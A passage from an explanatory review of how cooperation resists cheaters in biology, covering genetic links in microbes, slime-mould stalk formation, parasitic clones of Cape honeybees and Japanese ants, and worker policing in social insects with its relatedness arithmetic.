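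Linked cooperators had an advantage because they suffered less from cheaters that arose among their own descendants. In an unlinked lineage, one mutation can produce a cheater that exploits its relatives until the patch disperses. In a linked lineage, the same mutation also removes the essential private trait, so the mutant dies out at once, and producing a viable cheater takes two mutations. The advantage is slight because mutations that produce cheaters are rare. When mutations that destroy a function were 100 times as common as those that create one, linked cooperators had an advantage only if relatedness and the benefit were close to their highest values.

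Queller (2019), in *Pleiotropy and synergistic cooperation*, accepts that a genetic link between cooperation and a useful private trait may not last, but argues that it could still help cooperation to get started. Some cooperation is beneficial only when enough others cooperate. Suppose unrelated individuals meet in pairs, each loses 1 unit of fitness by cooperating, and each gains an extra 4 if both cooperate. Cooperators then do better than cheaters only if they make up more than a quarter of the population. The link could carry a rare cooperative gene past that threshold. Cooperation would then no longer need the link, and selection would not favour breaking it. Queller predicts that most links in nature will involve cooperation of this kind. He acknowledges a weakness in the argument, which is that a private benefit could push cheating past its own threshold in the same way.

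Bentley, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups*, challenge dos Santos and colleagues more directly. They argue that the ten generations of growth in the earlier model are too few for cheaters to do much damage, so links between traits had little to prevent. In their own model, each group starts from one cell and grows to a fixed size, after which its cells continue to die and be replaced. A cell can have or lack a cooperative trait, a private trait and a link between them. At each division, it has a one in 10,000 chance of losing any given trait, and mutations that restore a trait are 100 times rarer. The strength of the link is the chance that a mutation that removes one linked trait also removes the other.

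In groups of 200 cells founded by a linked cooperator, they tracked how long cheaters took to reach an average of 25%.

| Strength of the link | Time until cheaters average 25% |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 25 cell lifetimes |
| 0.5 | About 40 cell lifetimes |
| 1 | Not within 50 cell lifetimes |

Groups with many cheaters are more likely to die out, so groups that stay cooperative for longer start more new groups. Genetic links that make cheating costly therefore spread through the population, even though mutation could remove them. These links became important once a group produced about 5,000 to 10,000 cells over its lifetime, equivalent to 200 cells each replacing themselves 25 to 50 times. For some group sizes and lifespans, cooperation almost disappeared without links but persisted with them. Links also evolved when they carried a cost, and when each group was founded by two cells instead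 of one. They did not evolve when relatedness was close to zero.

The model's standard settings give cheaters a very large advantage. In its equations, a lone cheater among cooperators divides 20 times as fast as they do, while a cell that loses the private trait dies 20 times as fast. The two effects cancel in a cell that loses both. By comparison, the slime-mould cheater *chtB* leaves about one and a half times as many spores as its partner. Weaker cheaters would take longer to overrun a group, so links might matter only in groups that are larger or longer-lived than the model suggests. Many groups would still be large or long-lived enough, since even a *Hydra* has about 100,000 cells and replaces them continually.

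In both models, links slow the spread of cheaters within a group but cannot sustain cooperation among unrelated cells once mutation can break the links. Links can therefore supplement high relatedness but not replace it. Dos Santos and colleagues asked whether links allow cooperation at lower relatedness, and found that they don't. Bentley and colleagues mostly studied groups that begin as perfect clones, where the danger is mutation during a long life.

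### What genomes and experiments show

dos Santos and colleagues propose a test that could separate the explanations. If links preserve cooperation, it should survive when experimenters keep relatedness low. If cooperation favours links, both should disappear. *Microbial Primer* reports that quorum sensing persisted at high relatedness and disappeared at low relatedness in experiments on *P. aeruginosa* and *Staphylococcus aureus*. This fits the second prediction, but it is a fair test only if the bacteria needed the private traits in those experiments. On casein alone, for example, a LasR mutant has no adenosine to miss.

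To look for a wider pattern in the *P. aeruginosa* genome, Scott compared 41 cooperative genes with 274 private ones, all controlled by quorum sensing. He used earlier researchers' classification of the genes. The private genes show how much pleiotropy to expect when cheating is not an issue. The cooperative genes scored higher on all three of his measures of pleiotropy. Their proteins had about 65 more interactions with other proteins on average, databases typically listed two biological processes for each gene instead of one, and the genes were active across a range of conditions about 18% wider on his scale.

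The pattern was weaker among genes for antibiotic resistance and for two iron-binding molecules. In these sets, cooperative genes had more protein interactions but did not differ on the other two measures. The sets were smaller, so Scott may have missed a real difference.

The comparison shows that cooperation and pleiotropy are associated in at least one part of one bacterium's genome. As Scott says, it can't show which came first, because the pattern would be the same whichever caused the other. His measures also capture the private loss in the models only indirectly. A protein with many partners probably affects many traits, but we can't tell from the number of partners whether a cell that lost the protein would grow more slowly, or by how much. In the casein experiments, the typical cheater has also lost LasR itself rather than one of the genes it controls.

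### A developmental safeguard that enforces stalk-making

A mechanism can also restrain cheating without having evolved to do so. *Developmental constraints enforce altruism and avert the tragedy of the commons* (Belcher, Madgwick and colleagues, 2022) reports an example in *D. discoideum*. Strains contribute less to the stalk when they make up a smaller part of the group, because more of the benefit goes to others. From mixtures of three strains, the researchers estimated that the benefit of the stalk is about 12 times its cost. By Hamilton's rule, a strain should therefore contribute nothing when its relatedness to the group is below 1/12, or about 0.08.

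One test mixed up to 20 strains of amoebae in equal numbers. In a mixture of 20, each strain's relatedness to the group is 1/20, so the amoebae should have built no stalk. Contributions to the stalk did fall as the number of strains rose, and more of the fruiting bodies collapsed, but the amoebae never stopped building stalks.

Belcher and colleagues attribute this to the feedback that corrects the proportions of cell types in a slug. Prespore cells release substances that cause other cells to become stalk, and prestalk cells break those substances down. If too few cells are becoming stalk, the substances build up until some prespore cells switch. This corrects accidental errors in a clone, but in a mixture of many strains it causes cells that would otherwise have become spores to become stalk. Adding the feedback to their model raised the share of the variation in average stalk-making that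 the model explained from 50% to 89%.

The better fit is not strong evidence by itself, because the researchers chose the strength of the feedback to match the same data. But the idea also predicts that a strain supplying 5% of the cells can contribute less without penalty when its only partner supplies the other 95%, because that partner builds a nearly normal stalk and the substances do not accumulate. In a group of 20 equal strains, no other strain makes up the shortfall. As predicted, strains at 5% contributed significantly less in pairs than in groups of 20, though the test had few replicates.

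The researchers inferred contributions to the stalk from spore counts. This inference is uncertain because mixtures can produce extra spores even without a history of conflict. The collapsing fruiting bodies are more direct evidence that stalks were impaired.

The safeguard can work only on cells that respond to it. A mutant that ignores the substances could escape, unless it then fails to become spores, as *dimA* mutants do. Other mutants evidently do escape. When experimenters mixed a million founders, non-fruiting mutants spread even though they descended from a strain with the same feedback.

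## Clonal workers that parasitize colonies: Cape honeybees and a Japanese ant

Single founders and patchy growth limit cheaters by leaving them with only one another to exploit. Cheaters that can travel to new victims escape these limits, as asexual lineages of workers have done in South African honeybees and in a Japanese ant.

### How a Cape worker copies herself

A honeybee queen mates and lays nearly all of her colony's eggs. Fertilized eggs carry two sets of chromosomes and become females, either workers or queens. Unfertilized eggs carry one set and become males. Workers do not mate, so in most subspecies a worker that lays eggs has only sons.

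Workers of the Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, a subspecies from the far south of South Africa, produce daughters from unfertilized eggs, which biologists call thelytoky. Oldroyd, Aamidor and colleagues (2018), in *Viable Triploid Honey Bees (Apis mellifera capensis) Are Reliably Produced*, explain that the cell division that prepares a bee's egg leaves four nuclei with one set of chromosomes each. Normally three of them degenerate, and the fourth either fuses with a sperm or develops into a male. In a Cape worker's egg, two of the four fuse with each other and restore the double set. Wallberg, Pirk and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*, report that more than 99% of the eggs laid by Cape workers develop this way, compared with less than 1% in other subspecies.

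Together, the two nuclei usually hold both of the mother's versions of each gene, so the daughter is nearly a copy of her. Differences arise because paired chromosomes swap segments before they separate, which can leave the daughter with two copies of one version and none of the other.

If a worker of another subspecies lays eggs, her sons must mate with queens, which breaks up the combination of genes that made her successful. A Cape worker passes nearly the whole combination to her daughters. Neumann and Hepburn (2002), in *Behavioural basis for social parasitism of Cape honeybees (Apis mellifera capensis)*, point out that these daughters can invade new colonies immediately, with no sexual generation in between. Cape workers are also unusually well equipped to reproduce. Their ovaries have 10 to 20 egg-producing tubes, compared with 1 to 5 in other workers, and the parasitic egg-layers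 live three to five months instead of about six weeks.

### The descendants of one worker

Another subspecies, *A. m. scutellata*, lives north of the Cape bee's range, and a belt of natural hybrids separates the two. The belt seems to have been stable until 1990, when beekeepers moved Cape colonies north across it and Cape workers began taking over *scutellata* hives. Neumann and Hepburn report an estimated loss of 30,000 colonies in their review. In *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, Neumann and Pirk (2019) report that the parasites have destroyed thousands of colonies a year since 1990 and occupy about 275,000 square kilometres, more than the area of the United Kingdom.

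All of these parasites appear to descend from one worker. Geneticists examined variable stretches of DNA in parasites from across the north and found no more than two versions of each, apart from a few new mutations. One bee can carry at most two versions, and a population founded by many bees would carry more.

Beekeeping still helps the lineage spread. Commercial beekeepers who move their hives suffer more infestations than hobbyists who keep theirs in one place. Opening and smoking a hive distracts the guards, and combs moved between hives can carry parasites.

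### How a takeover proceeds

Some Cape workers enter a host colony by mistake, since young bees often return to the wrong hive. Others seem to search for hosts. Neumann and Hepburn describe an experiment in which researchers marked 12,034 workers from Cape, *scutellata* and hybrid colonies in three small apiaries. Ten days later, 579 were in a different colony in the same apiary and 89 had moved to another apiary. Cape bees moved between apiaries more often than the other two groups combined. But over 80% of the Cape bees that did so came from a single colony, so the habit may be limited to certain families. Guards at the hive entrance offer little protection. Beekman, Wossler and colleagues found that *scutellata* guards treat the parasites no differently from other bees (*Parasitic Cape honey bee workers (Apis mellifera capensis) are not given differential treatment*).

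Inside the hive, the invader tends to avoid the queen and gets host workers to feed her. Her ovaries develop, and she begins to produce a queen's scent. Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002) reported in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* that workers of this lineage activate their ovaries even in colonies that still have a queen.

Later evidence suggests that the queen does restrain most of the parasites. Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues (2018), in *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens*, collected 28 parasites from *scutellata* colonies with a queen and 36 from colonies without one. Only three of the 28 had active ovaries, all at an early stage, whereas all 36 of the others did. The main component of queen scent made up 8% of the secretions from the parasites' mandibular glands when a queen was present and 66% when she was absent.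 However, the researchers did not assign parasites to colonies, so the colonies that still had queens may have been at an earlier stage of infestation, with younger parasites. These results are consistent with the earlier finding if a few parasites lay despite the queen and the rest start once she has gone.

The parasites' eggs must then survive worker policing, in which workers in a colony with a queen usually eat eggs that other workers have laid. Martin and colleagues found that the parasites' eggs escape it. According to Neumann and Hepburn, this is probably because host workers remove these eggs less often than eggs laid by *scutellata* workers, and because the parasites first lay on the outer combs, away from the queen, where policing seems to be weaker. The parasites also lay one egg in each cell, as a queen does, whereas other laying workers often put several in a cell that can raise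 only one larva.

Host workers feed the parasite larvae more than they feed their own, which makes the parasites more queen-like as adults. One host colony may raise between 3,000 and 10,000 parasites. At some point the host queen disappears. Neumann and Hepburn knew of no study that had established why, and suggested that the parasites might attack her, that she might go hungry, or that her scent might weaken as she runs out of cells to lay in. The parasites' own scent then prevents the colony from raising a replacement.

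The parasites do little foraging or nursing, so the colony shrinks as the remaining host workers die. The colony lasts about nine weeks on average and up to four months. The surviving parasites leave, sometimes in swarms that can merge with other colonies.

### Who cheats whom

The parasites' relatedness is close to 1 with one another but close to 0 with the host workers they exploit. Under Hamilton's rule, selection therefore favours a parasite that takes food from the hosts even if they lose far more offspring than she gains. The parasites' high relatedness to one another doesn't protect the hosts, because the hosts are not part of the clone.

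The takeover is therefore a case of one clone exploiting outsiders. It still meets the definition of cheating that Leeks and colleagues use, because host workers evolved to nurse related larvae and the parasites benefit from that care. It also meets the narrower definition, because the lineage descends from bees that worked for their own colonies. In the terms used for slime moulds, the lineage is an obligate cheater, because it cannot keep a colony going without hosts. Ordinary Cape workers are more like facultative cheaters, because they can parasitize other colonies but can also lay eggs in their own queenless colony and keep it alive for up to eight months.

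### Do clone-mates spare their host?

Parasites that share a host could gain by exploiting it slowly. Suppose a colony can raise 6,000 parasites if they lay eggs at a moderate pace, but only 4,000 if they lay so fast that the hosts die early. A clone that has the colony to itself does best by laying at the moderate pace.

The outcome changes if two unrelated strains share the colony. If both lay moderately, each gets 3,000 offspring. If one lays faster, the colony might raise 5,000, with 3,750 from the fast strain and 1,250 from the moderate one. If both lay faster, each gets 2,000. Each strain therefore has more offspring if it lays fast, whatever the other does, although both would have more if they both laid moderately than if they both laid fast.

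The evidence suggests that today's parasites lack the restraint we might expect among members of a single clone. Neumann and Hepburn report that the lineage seems to kill its hosts faster than laying workers from Port Elizabeth, in the Cape bee's own range. It is also worse at spreading. Late in an infestation, the parasites often lay several eggs in the same cell, which wastes the eggs of clone-mates. This is only a rough indication that they lack restraint, since by then there may be few empty cells left and few host workers to tend them.

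One explanation is competition early in the outbreak, when Neumann and Hepburn think several Cape strains were using the same hosts. The strain that laid fastest would have won, however much it harmed the colony. Mumoki and colleagues call this selection short-sighted. With its rivals gone, the clone would benefit from laying more slowly, but slower laying can't easily evolve. A slower-laying mutant would share its host with clone-mates that lacked the mutation. Relatedness at that gene would be close to zero, as it is for a new cheating mutation, and the mutant would leave fewer offspring than its clone-mates in the colony. The mutation could spread only if parasites carrying it often had a host to themselves.

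High virulence can also persist because new hosts are easy to reach. A parasitic lineage declines unless each infested colony causes, on average, at least one new infestation before it dies. A colony that dies after nine weeks has less than a fifth as long to do so as one that lasts a year. Nine weeks is enough when beekeepers keep many hives close together and move them around.

### One gene or several?

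Biologists disagree about how many genetic changes it takes to produce a Cape bee. Crosses between Cape bees and a European subspecies suggested that thelytoky depends on a single recessive gene, so a worker needs two copies of the variant. Researchers traced the gene to a region of chromosome 13 and proposed that a deletion of nine DNA letters causes thelytoky. A later study could not confirm the link and found the same deletion in subspecies whose workers do not reproduce by thelytoky.

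Wallberg and colleagues compared the genomes of 10 Cape bees with those of 20 bees from two other African subspecies. Most of the genome was very similar, but 730 single-letter variants, spread over 13 chromosomes, were much more common in one group than in the other, and 45 separated the two groups completely. The regions around these variants also showed signs of recent selection in Cape bees. The researchers concluded that several genes probably contribute to parasitism. However, the comparison cannot show what each gene does, and some of the differences may reflect adaptation to the Cape's climate and plants.

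Earlier researchers suggested that thelytoky is caused solely by a change to a single DNA letter, which replaces one building block of a protein. *Attack of the dark clones* could not test this idea because it had no data on that part of the gene, but its results suggest that several regions of the genome affect the number of egg-producing tubes. The candidate gene lies near *Ethr*, one of the few genes at which Wallberg and colleagues found complete differences. Neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters.

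These findings are compatible if one gene switches on thelytoky and others determine how well a laying worker competes. A single switch would not explain the outbreak, because nearly all Cape workers can produce daughters, yet only one worker's descendants took over the north. Neumann and Pirk suggest that selection favoured this lineage because it produces queen scent quickly and resists the scent of host queens.

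### How colonies resist

Cape colonies have lived with parasitic workers for much longer than *scutellata* colonies have, and Neumann and Hepburn knew of no report of a Cape colony dwindling in the same way. This may be partly because queenless Cape colonies reject workers with developed ovaries more readily than queenless *scutellata* colonies do. Stricter policing of eggs is probably not a reason. In *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)*, Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002) expected less policing in Cape colonies, because thelytoky makes workers as closely related to worker-laid eggs as to the queen's.

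Parasitism is still common in the Cape. In *Social parasitism of queens and workers in the Cape honeybee*, Moritz, Lattorff and colleagues removed the queens from ten Cape colonies and kept removing the replacements the bees tried to raise. From the fifteenth day, 50 of the 68 developing queens were the offspring of outside queens or workers, and 18 were the offspring of the colony's own bees. Such a takeover need not destroy the colony, because if a parasitic worker's daughter becomes a queen and mates, her workers do their normal jobs as long as she is present. Researchers have not seen infested *scutellata* colonies raise a Cape queen, so these colonies have no such way to recover.

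*Scutellata* colonies have some defences. Neumann and Pirk put newly emerged workers of three kinds into four *scutellata* colonies, 50 of each kind per colony, and checked for them twice a day for ten days. After a 36-hour break, they repeated the test with new bees. The table gives the average share that disappeared each day.

| Workers introduced | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic clone | 19.7% | 39.4% |
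| Other Cape workers | 16.8% | 31.4% |
| Unrelated *scutellata* workers | 13.8% | 21.3% |

The hosts removed most of the parasites before their ovaries could develop, which takes six and a half days on average. Neumann and Pirk infer that colonies learn from a first invasion. That is plausible, but every colony was first exposed in the first test, so the bees might have become more hostile over those two weeks for some other reason. Even the *scutellata* strangers disappeared faster the second time, though the difference was not significant by this daily measure. The researchers also introduced young bees by hand, while natural invaders may be older and further developed. Colonies are still being lost despite this resistance.

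### Ants that lay but do not work

In the Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, cheaters and their victims are more alike because both reproduce asexually. The species has no queens. Every female lays eggs when she is young and works when she is older. Some colonies also contain larger ants that have more egg-producing tubes and do little except lay eggs.

The large ants' avoidance of work makes them cheaters only if they differ genetically from their nestmates. If they had the same genes, they would simply be specialized egg-layers, like queens. Researchers sorted the ants in one population by genetic markers and found 30 types. One type consisted entirely of large ants in all four generations sampled, so it was a separate lineage. Some other types also produce large ants occasionally, probably when food is plentiful. Large and normal ants from the same population were more closely related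 to each other than to normal ants elsewhere, which means that the cheaters evolved from cooperators of their own species.

Shigeto Dobata and Kazuki Tsuji measured how cheating affects the cheaters and their colonies. Ryukyu Shimpo's *Researchers find that ants that do not work live longer* (2013) reports that the cheaters outlived the workers because the workers had to do the cheaters' share of the work. The cheaters' offspring did not work either. In Dobata and Tsuji's laboratory colonies, cheaters also left more offspring than the workers living with them, but groups of only cheaters raised none. In the field, normal ants reproduce less in colonies with a higher proportion of large ants. Selection therefore favours cheaters within colonies but works against them between colonies.

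Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues (2011), in *Persistence of the single lineage of transmissible 'social cancer'*, estimated from genetic differences that the Japanese ant's cheater lineage has lasted between 200 and 9,200 generations. Even the lower figure is far longer than one colony's decline. The cheaters cannot survive without cooperators, so the lineage would die out with the colonies it ruins if its members did not move to other colonies first.

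Moving too easily would also be dangerous, because cheaters that reached every colony could destroy the whole population, including themselves. Dobata and colleagues found that ants from distant colonies differed more genetically than ants from nearby ones, which suggests that most movement is local. Cheaters can then ruin the colonies in one area while those further away remain free of them. *Scutellata* lost much of this protection when beekeepers began to carry infested hives across the country.

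It is less clear how the cheaters get in, because *P. punctatus* colonies are usually hostile to strangers. *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus* describes cooperation between unrelated *P. punctatus* ants, and a cheater might enter when two colonies merge. Another asexual ant, *Cerapachys biroi*, seems to keep cheater lineages out. *Non-nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure in the parthenogenetic ant Cerapachys biroi* (Kronauer, Tsuji and colleagues, 2013) reports that its colonies on Okinawa reject foreign workers, especially those from other lineages. No colony contained more than one lineage, and average relatedness within colonies was 0.99. As in microbes, such recognition can confine a new cheater to the colony where she arose.

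### Is "social cancer" a good name?

Oldroyd (2002), in *The Cape honeybee*, called the parasitic clone a social cancer, and Dobata and colleagues use the same term for the ants. Like tumour cells, the parasites descend from cooperators, do not respond to the signals that normally limit reproduction, and multiply on resources that others supply until the group fails.

The comparison with cancer is misleading about relatedness. A tumour begins with a mutation in one of the body's own cells, so it is genetically almost identical to the cells it harms. The Cape parasites come from outside and are not closely related to the colonies they destroy. The ants are an intermediate case, because their cheaters arose within the same population as their victims but now belong to a separate lineage. In both species the cheaters also outlive their hosts, whereas most tumours die with the body. They are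 more like the few tumours that pass from one animal to another, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils.

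## Worker policing in bees, wasps and ants

Martin and colleagues found that parasitic Cape workers succeed partly because host workers fail to remove their eggs. Most workers that lay eggs in a colony with a queen are less successful. In most species of bee, wasp and ant, including most honeybees, workers cannot mate but can still lay unfertilized eggs that become sons. A worker that does so cheats the others, because her sons use food and space that could have gone to the queen's offspring, and she works less while laying.

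Worker policing includes eating other workers' eggs and attacking the workers that lay them. Honeybees remove the eggs within hours, and some ants mutilate a nestmate they catch laying, according to *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004). In some wasps, the queen also polices the workers.

### Why a worker may prefer brothers to nephews

In 1988 the biologist Francis Ratnieks worked out when selection should favour policing. His argument depends on how closely a worker is related to the different males her colony could raise.

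A male has no father and carries half of his mother's genes, so a worker is related to her own son by 0.5. She got half of her genes from the queen, and a brother has a one in two chance of carrying any one of those genes, so she is related to her brothers by 0.25.

Her relatedness to other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen has mated with. Since a male has only one set of chromosomes, all his sperm are identical. Two workers with the same father share everything they got from him and, on average, half of what they got from the queen, so their relatedness is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Workers with different fathers share only the 0.25. If the queen uses the sperm of k males equally, two workers have the same father with probability 1/k, and their average relatedness is 0.25 + 0.5/k. A nephew carries half of his mother's genes, so

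relatedness to another worker's son = 0.125 + 0.25/k

| Queen's matings, k | Own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son | Gain if a queen's son replaces another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A worker is always most closely related to her own sons. But if the queen has mated more than twice, the worker also gains when the queen's sons replace other workers' sons. Selection can then favour workers that eat one another's eggs, even though each would pass on more genes by laying her own.

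### What happens to workers' eggs

Honeybees were a good species in which to look for policing because their queens mate with 10 to 20 males. In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher compared the survival of male eggs laid by queens and by workers in colonies with a queen. After 24 hours, 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs remained (45%), compared with 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7%), so a worker's egg was about 1.5% as likely to survive as a queen's.

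Workers removed more than half of the queen's eggs in some policing trials, mostly because of the method. Experimenters move the eggs with forceps, usually into unrelated colonies. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that when nobody moved the eggs, workers over two days mistakenly removed only 9.6% of queen-laid eggs from the cells used to raise males and 4.1% from those used to raise workers. The queen refilled most of the emptied cells within three days. Pirk (2001), in *Reproductive conflicts in honeybee colonies*, likewise concluded that the usual trials exaggerate how many eggs workers remove, because workers also recognize eggs from other colonies. The large difference in removal between queen-laid and worker-laid eggs still shows that workers treat them differently.

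Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, looked for workers' eggs in colonies whose bees could move freely. He chose colonies in which many workers carried a version of an enzyme that their queen lacked, so he could identify some of the eggs she could not have laid. After correcting for the worker-laid eggs he could not identify, he estimated that workers had laid 2.75% of the male eggs he collected every two hours and 0.29% of those he collected after 16 hours. In a separate test, workers removed about 2.6% of the remaining worker-laid eggs each minute, so half were gone in under half an hour.

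From these figures, Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs, though anything from 4% to 14% would fit his data. Only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Workers therefore police many eggs even in a normal colony, but very few workers lay them. Visscher estimated roughly one in 10,000, or three or four bees in a colony the size of his.

Workers probably recognize the queen's eggs by their chemical coating. The evidence is clearest in the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus*. Moore and Liebig (2010) explain in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* that eggs from an established queen carry waxy compounds that workers' eggs lack. When experimenters coated workers' eggs with the queen's compounds, workers destroyed fewer of those eggs.

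These ants also learn which eggs to accept. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* describes groups of workers that lived without a queen for nine weeks. At the start, they let at most 4% of worker-laid eggs survive for a day. By the end, survival rose to 77% in groups regularly given worker-laid eggs, compared with 24% in groups given queen-laid eggs and 18% in groups given no eggs. Policing could therefore weaken in a colony where worker-laid eggs became common, although these experiments did not test colonies with a queen.

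### Colony efficiency as a rival explanation

Workers might also police one another because unchecked laying makes the whole colony less productive. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, describe several ways this could happen. Workers that compete to lay spend less time finding food and feeding larvae. They may lay more male eggs than the colony can raise. They may also mistakenly replace the queen's female eggs with their own male eggs, which would leave the colony with fewer new workers or queens.

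Selection can favour policing where relatedness alone would not, if worker laying even modestly reduces the colony's output. Suppose a queen has mated once and her colony raises 100 new queens and 100 males. A worker is related to the new queens, her sisters, by 0.75, to the queen's sons by 0.25 and to other workers' sons by 0.375. Her relatedness to all 200 therefore adds up to 75 + 25 = 100 if the males are the queen's sons, and 75 + 37.5 = 112.5 if they are other workers' sons. Selection still favours policing if worker laying would reduce the colony's output of both sexes by more than a ninth, since that would bring 112.5 below 100.

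If policing depends on relatedness, workers should have many sons where the queen mates once and few where she mates many times. This pattern need not appear if policing depends on efficiency. Hammond and Keller tested for it using genetic data on males from colonies with queens in 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps). After allowing for shared ancestry, they found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to workers' sons than to the queen's sons, yet in 30 of these, workers produced less than a tenth of the males.

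Hammond and Keller's comparison of 50 species is good evidence that relatedness alone does not determine who produces the males, but weaker evidence about why policing evolves. Workers may have few sons because others eat their eggs or because they rarely lay, and the parentage of adult males doesn't show which. At most seven of the species had the family structure in which relatedness favours policing, so although Hammond and Keller had enough data to detect a large effect of relatedness, they could have missed a small one.

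Relatedness and colony efficiency may together explain worker policing. In the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica*, earlier researchers found policing only in colonies whose queen had mated several times, as the relatedness explanation predicts. The European hornet, *Vespa crabro*, fits the efficiency explanation better, because its workers police one another even though its queens typically mate once.

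Carpenter ant queens mate only once, and relatedness stays the same as a colony grows. Moore and Liebig gave workers eggs and counted the survivors a day later. No worker-laid eggs survived in colonies of more than 1,000 workers, while median survival was 90% in colonies of 60 to 80. Relatedness cannot explain this difference. A simple version of the efficiency explanation cannot explain it either, because diverting work into raising males should harm small colonies most.

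Moore and Liebig suggest that laying eggs in a young colony may harm a worker's own interests so much that she refrains even without policing, because the colony will produce many more males and queens if it survives to maturity. Alternatively, workers in small colonies may be unable to tell the queen's eggs from workers' eggs, because a young queen's eggs lack most of the compounds that mark an established queen's. Workers that tried to police would then risk eating the queen's eggs.

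### How policing produces altruism

Policing can also discourage workers from laying in the first place. *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) calls this response acquiescence. Suppose a queen has mated ten times, and a worker that lays an egg neglects so much work that the colony raises 0.1 fewer new queens. She is related to new queens by 0.3, so her loss is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If her son is certain to replace one of the queen's sons, she gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is more than she loses. If policing cuts that chance to 1.5%, her expected gain falls to about 0.004, and she does better by working.

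Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested whether this happens in nature by comparing nine species of wasp and the honeybee, all with one queen per colony. They defined the effectiveness of policing as 1 minus the survival of workers' eggs relative to the queen's. They estimated how many workers lay eggs by counting those with active ovaries, using their own dissections or published ones. The table gives their figures for five of the ten species.

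| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp, *Vespula vulgaris* | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| *Dolichovespula saxonica* | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Paper wasp, *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

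Across all ten species, fewer workers reproduced where policing was more effective, a very strong correlation (−0.94). Wenseleers and Ratnieks call this enforced altruism, because workers give up reproduction in response to policing. In colonies with a queen, fewer workers refrained from reproducing where they were more closely related to the offspring they help to raise, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their restraint were purely voluntary.

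In colonies without a queen, where the usual policing stops, higher relatedness was associated with fewer laying workers. Relatedness therefore seems to favour voluntary restraint but weaken selection for policing. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* (Davies and Gardner 2018) draws the same distinction. An earlier model had found that a gene for worker sterility sometimes spreads more easily when queens mate twice than when they mate once. Davies and Gardner show that this result depended on assuming that the gene completely sterilises every worker expressing it. Once they allowed genes with partial effects, single mating never hindered voluntary, altruistic sterility, though they agree that it hinders policing.

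A correlation, here across only ten species, cannot prove that policing causes workers' restraint. Comparing colonies with and without a queen cannot prove it either, because removing the queen also removes the scent that suppresses workers' ovaries. But honeybee workers' restraint is hard to explain by high relatedness, since they had the lowest relatedness of the ten species and the fewest active ovaries when a queen was present.

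Wenseleers and Ratnieks also found that policing tended to be less effective where workers were more closely related. This supports the relatedness explanation and seems to conflict with Hammond and Keller's result, but Hammond and Keller counted males in a broad range of species, while Wenseleers and Ratnieks measured egg survival in a much narrower range. The hornet is an exception to the trend among those ten species, which suggests that relatedness influences policing but isn't necessary for it.

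### Cape bees that eat one another's eggs

Relatedness and efficiency often both favour policing, so the best way to separate their effects is to find species where relatedness gives workers no reason to police. One is the Cape honeybee, whose workers produce near-copies of themselves. A worker is therefore as closely related, on average, to another worker's daughter as to a daughter of the queen. If the queen has mated ten times, average relatedness is 0.3 in both cases, and a different number of matings would change both values equally.

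Pirk applies Hamilton's rule to this case. Let B be the number of offspring that a colony raises with policing and C the number it raises without, and let r_q and r_w be a worker's relatedness to the queen's offspring and to other workers' offspring. Selection favours policing when

B × r_q > C × r_w

In Cape bees r_q equals r_w, so selection favors policing only if it makes the colony more productive (B > C). A worker still has a strong incentive to lay eggs, because her relatedness to her own daughters is nearly 1.

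Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks (2003), in *Cape honeybees, Apis mellifera capensis, police worker-laid eggs*, tested whether Cape bees police. They put 2,480 eggs laid by queens and workers into three Cape colonies and two *scutellata* colonies, whose workers lay male eggs, and checked the eggs after 2, 4 and 24 hours. Both subspecies removed worker-laid eggs faster than queen-laid eggs, whichever subspecies had laid them. After a day, about 20% of worker-laid eggs remained in the *scutellata* colonies, and about 1% of the eggs from *scutellata* workers remained in the Cape colonies.

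Pirk and colleagues conclude that worker reproduction is costly and that efficiency maintains policing in Cape bees, but their experiment did not measure that cost. Cape bees might instead have inherited policing from ancestors whose workers laid male eggs, when relatedness still favoured it. Both subspecies discriminated against each other's worker-laid eggs, which suggests that they use the same cue and that the behaviour is older than the split between them. Workers sometimes eat the queen's eggs by mistake, so selection should remove policing if it brings no benefit, but that could take a long time.

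Policing also varies among Cape colonies. Beekman and colleagues reported one that did not police. Pirk (2002) found that colonies whose workers laid more eggs also removed more, possibly because workers' eggs trigger policing. Pirk had earlier found that changes in the environment also affected egg removal, perhaps because colonies put other tasks first. This variation would make sense if policing had only a small advantage in Cape bees, or if it were slowly disappearing.

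### Executions in a clonal ant

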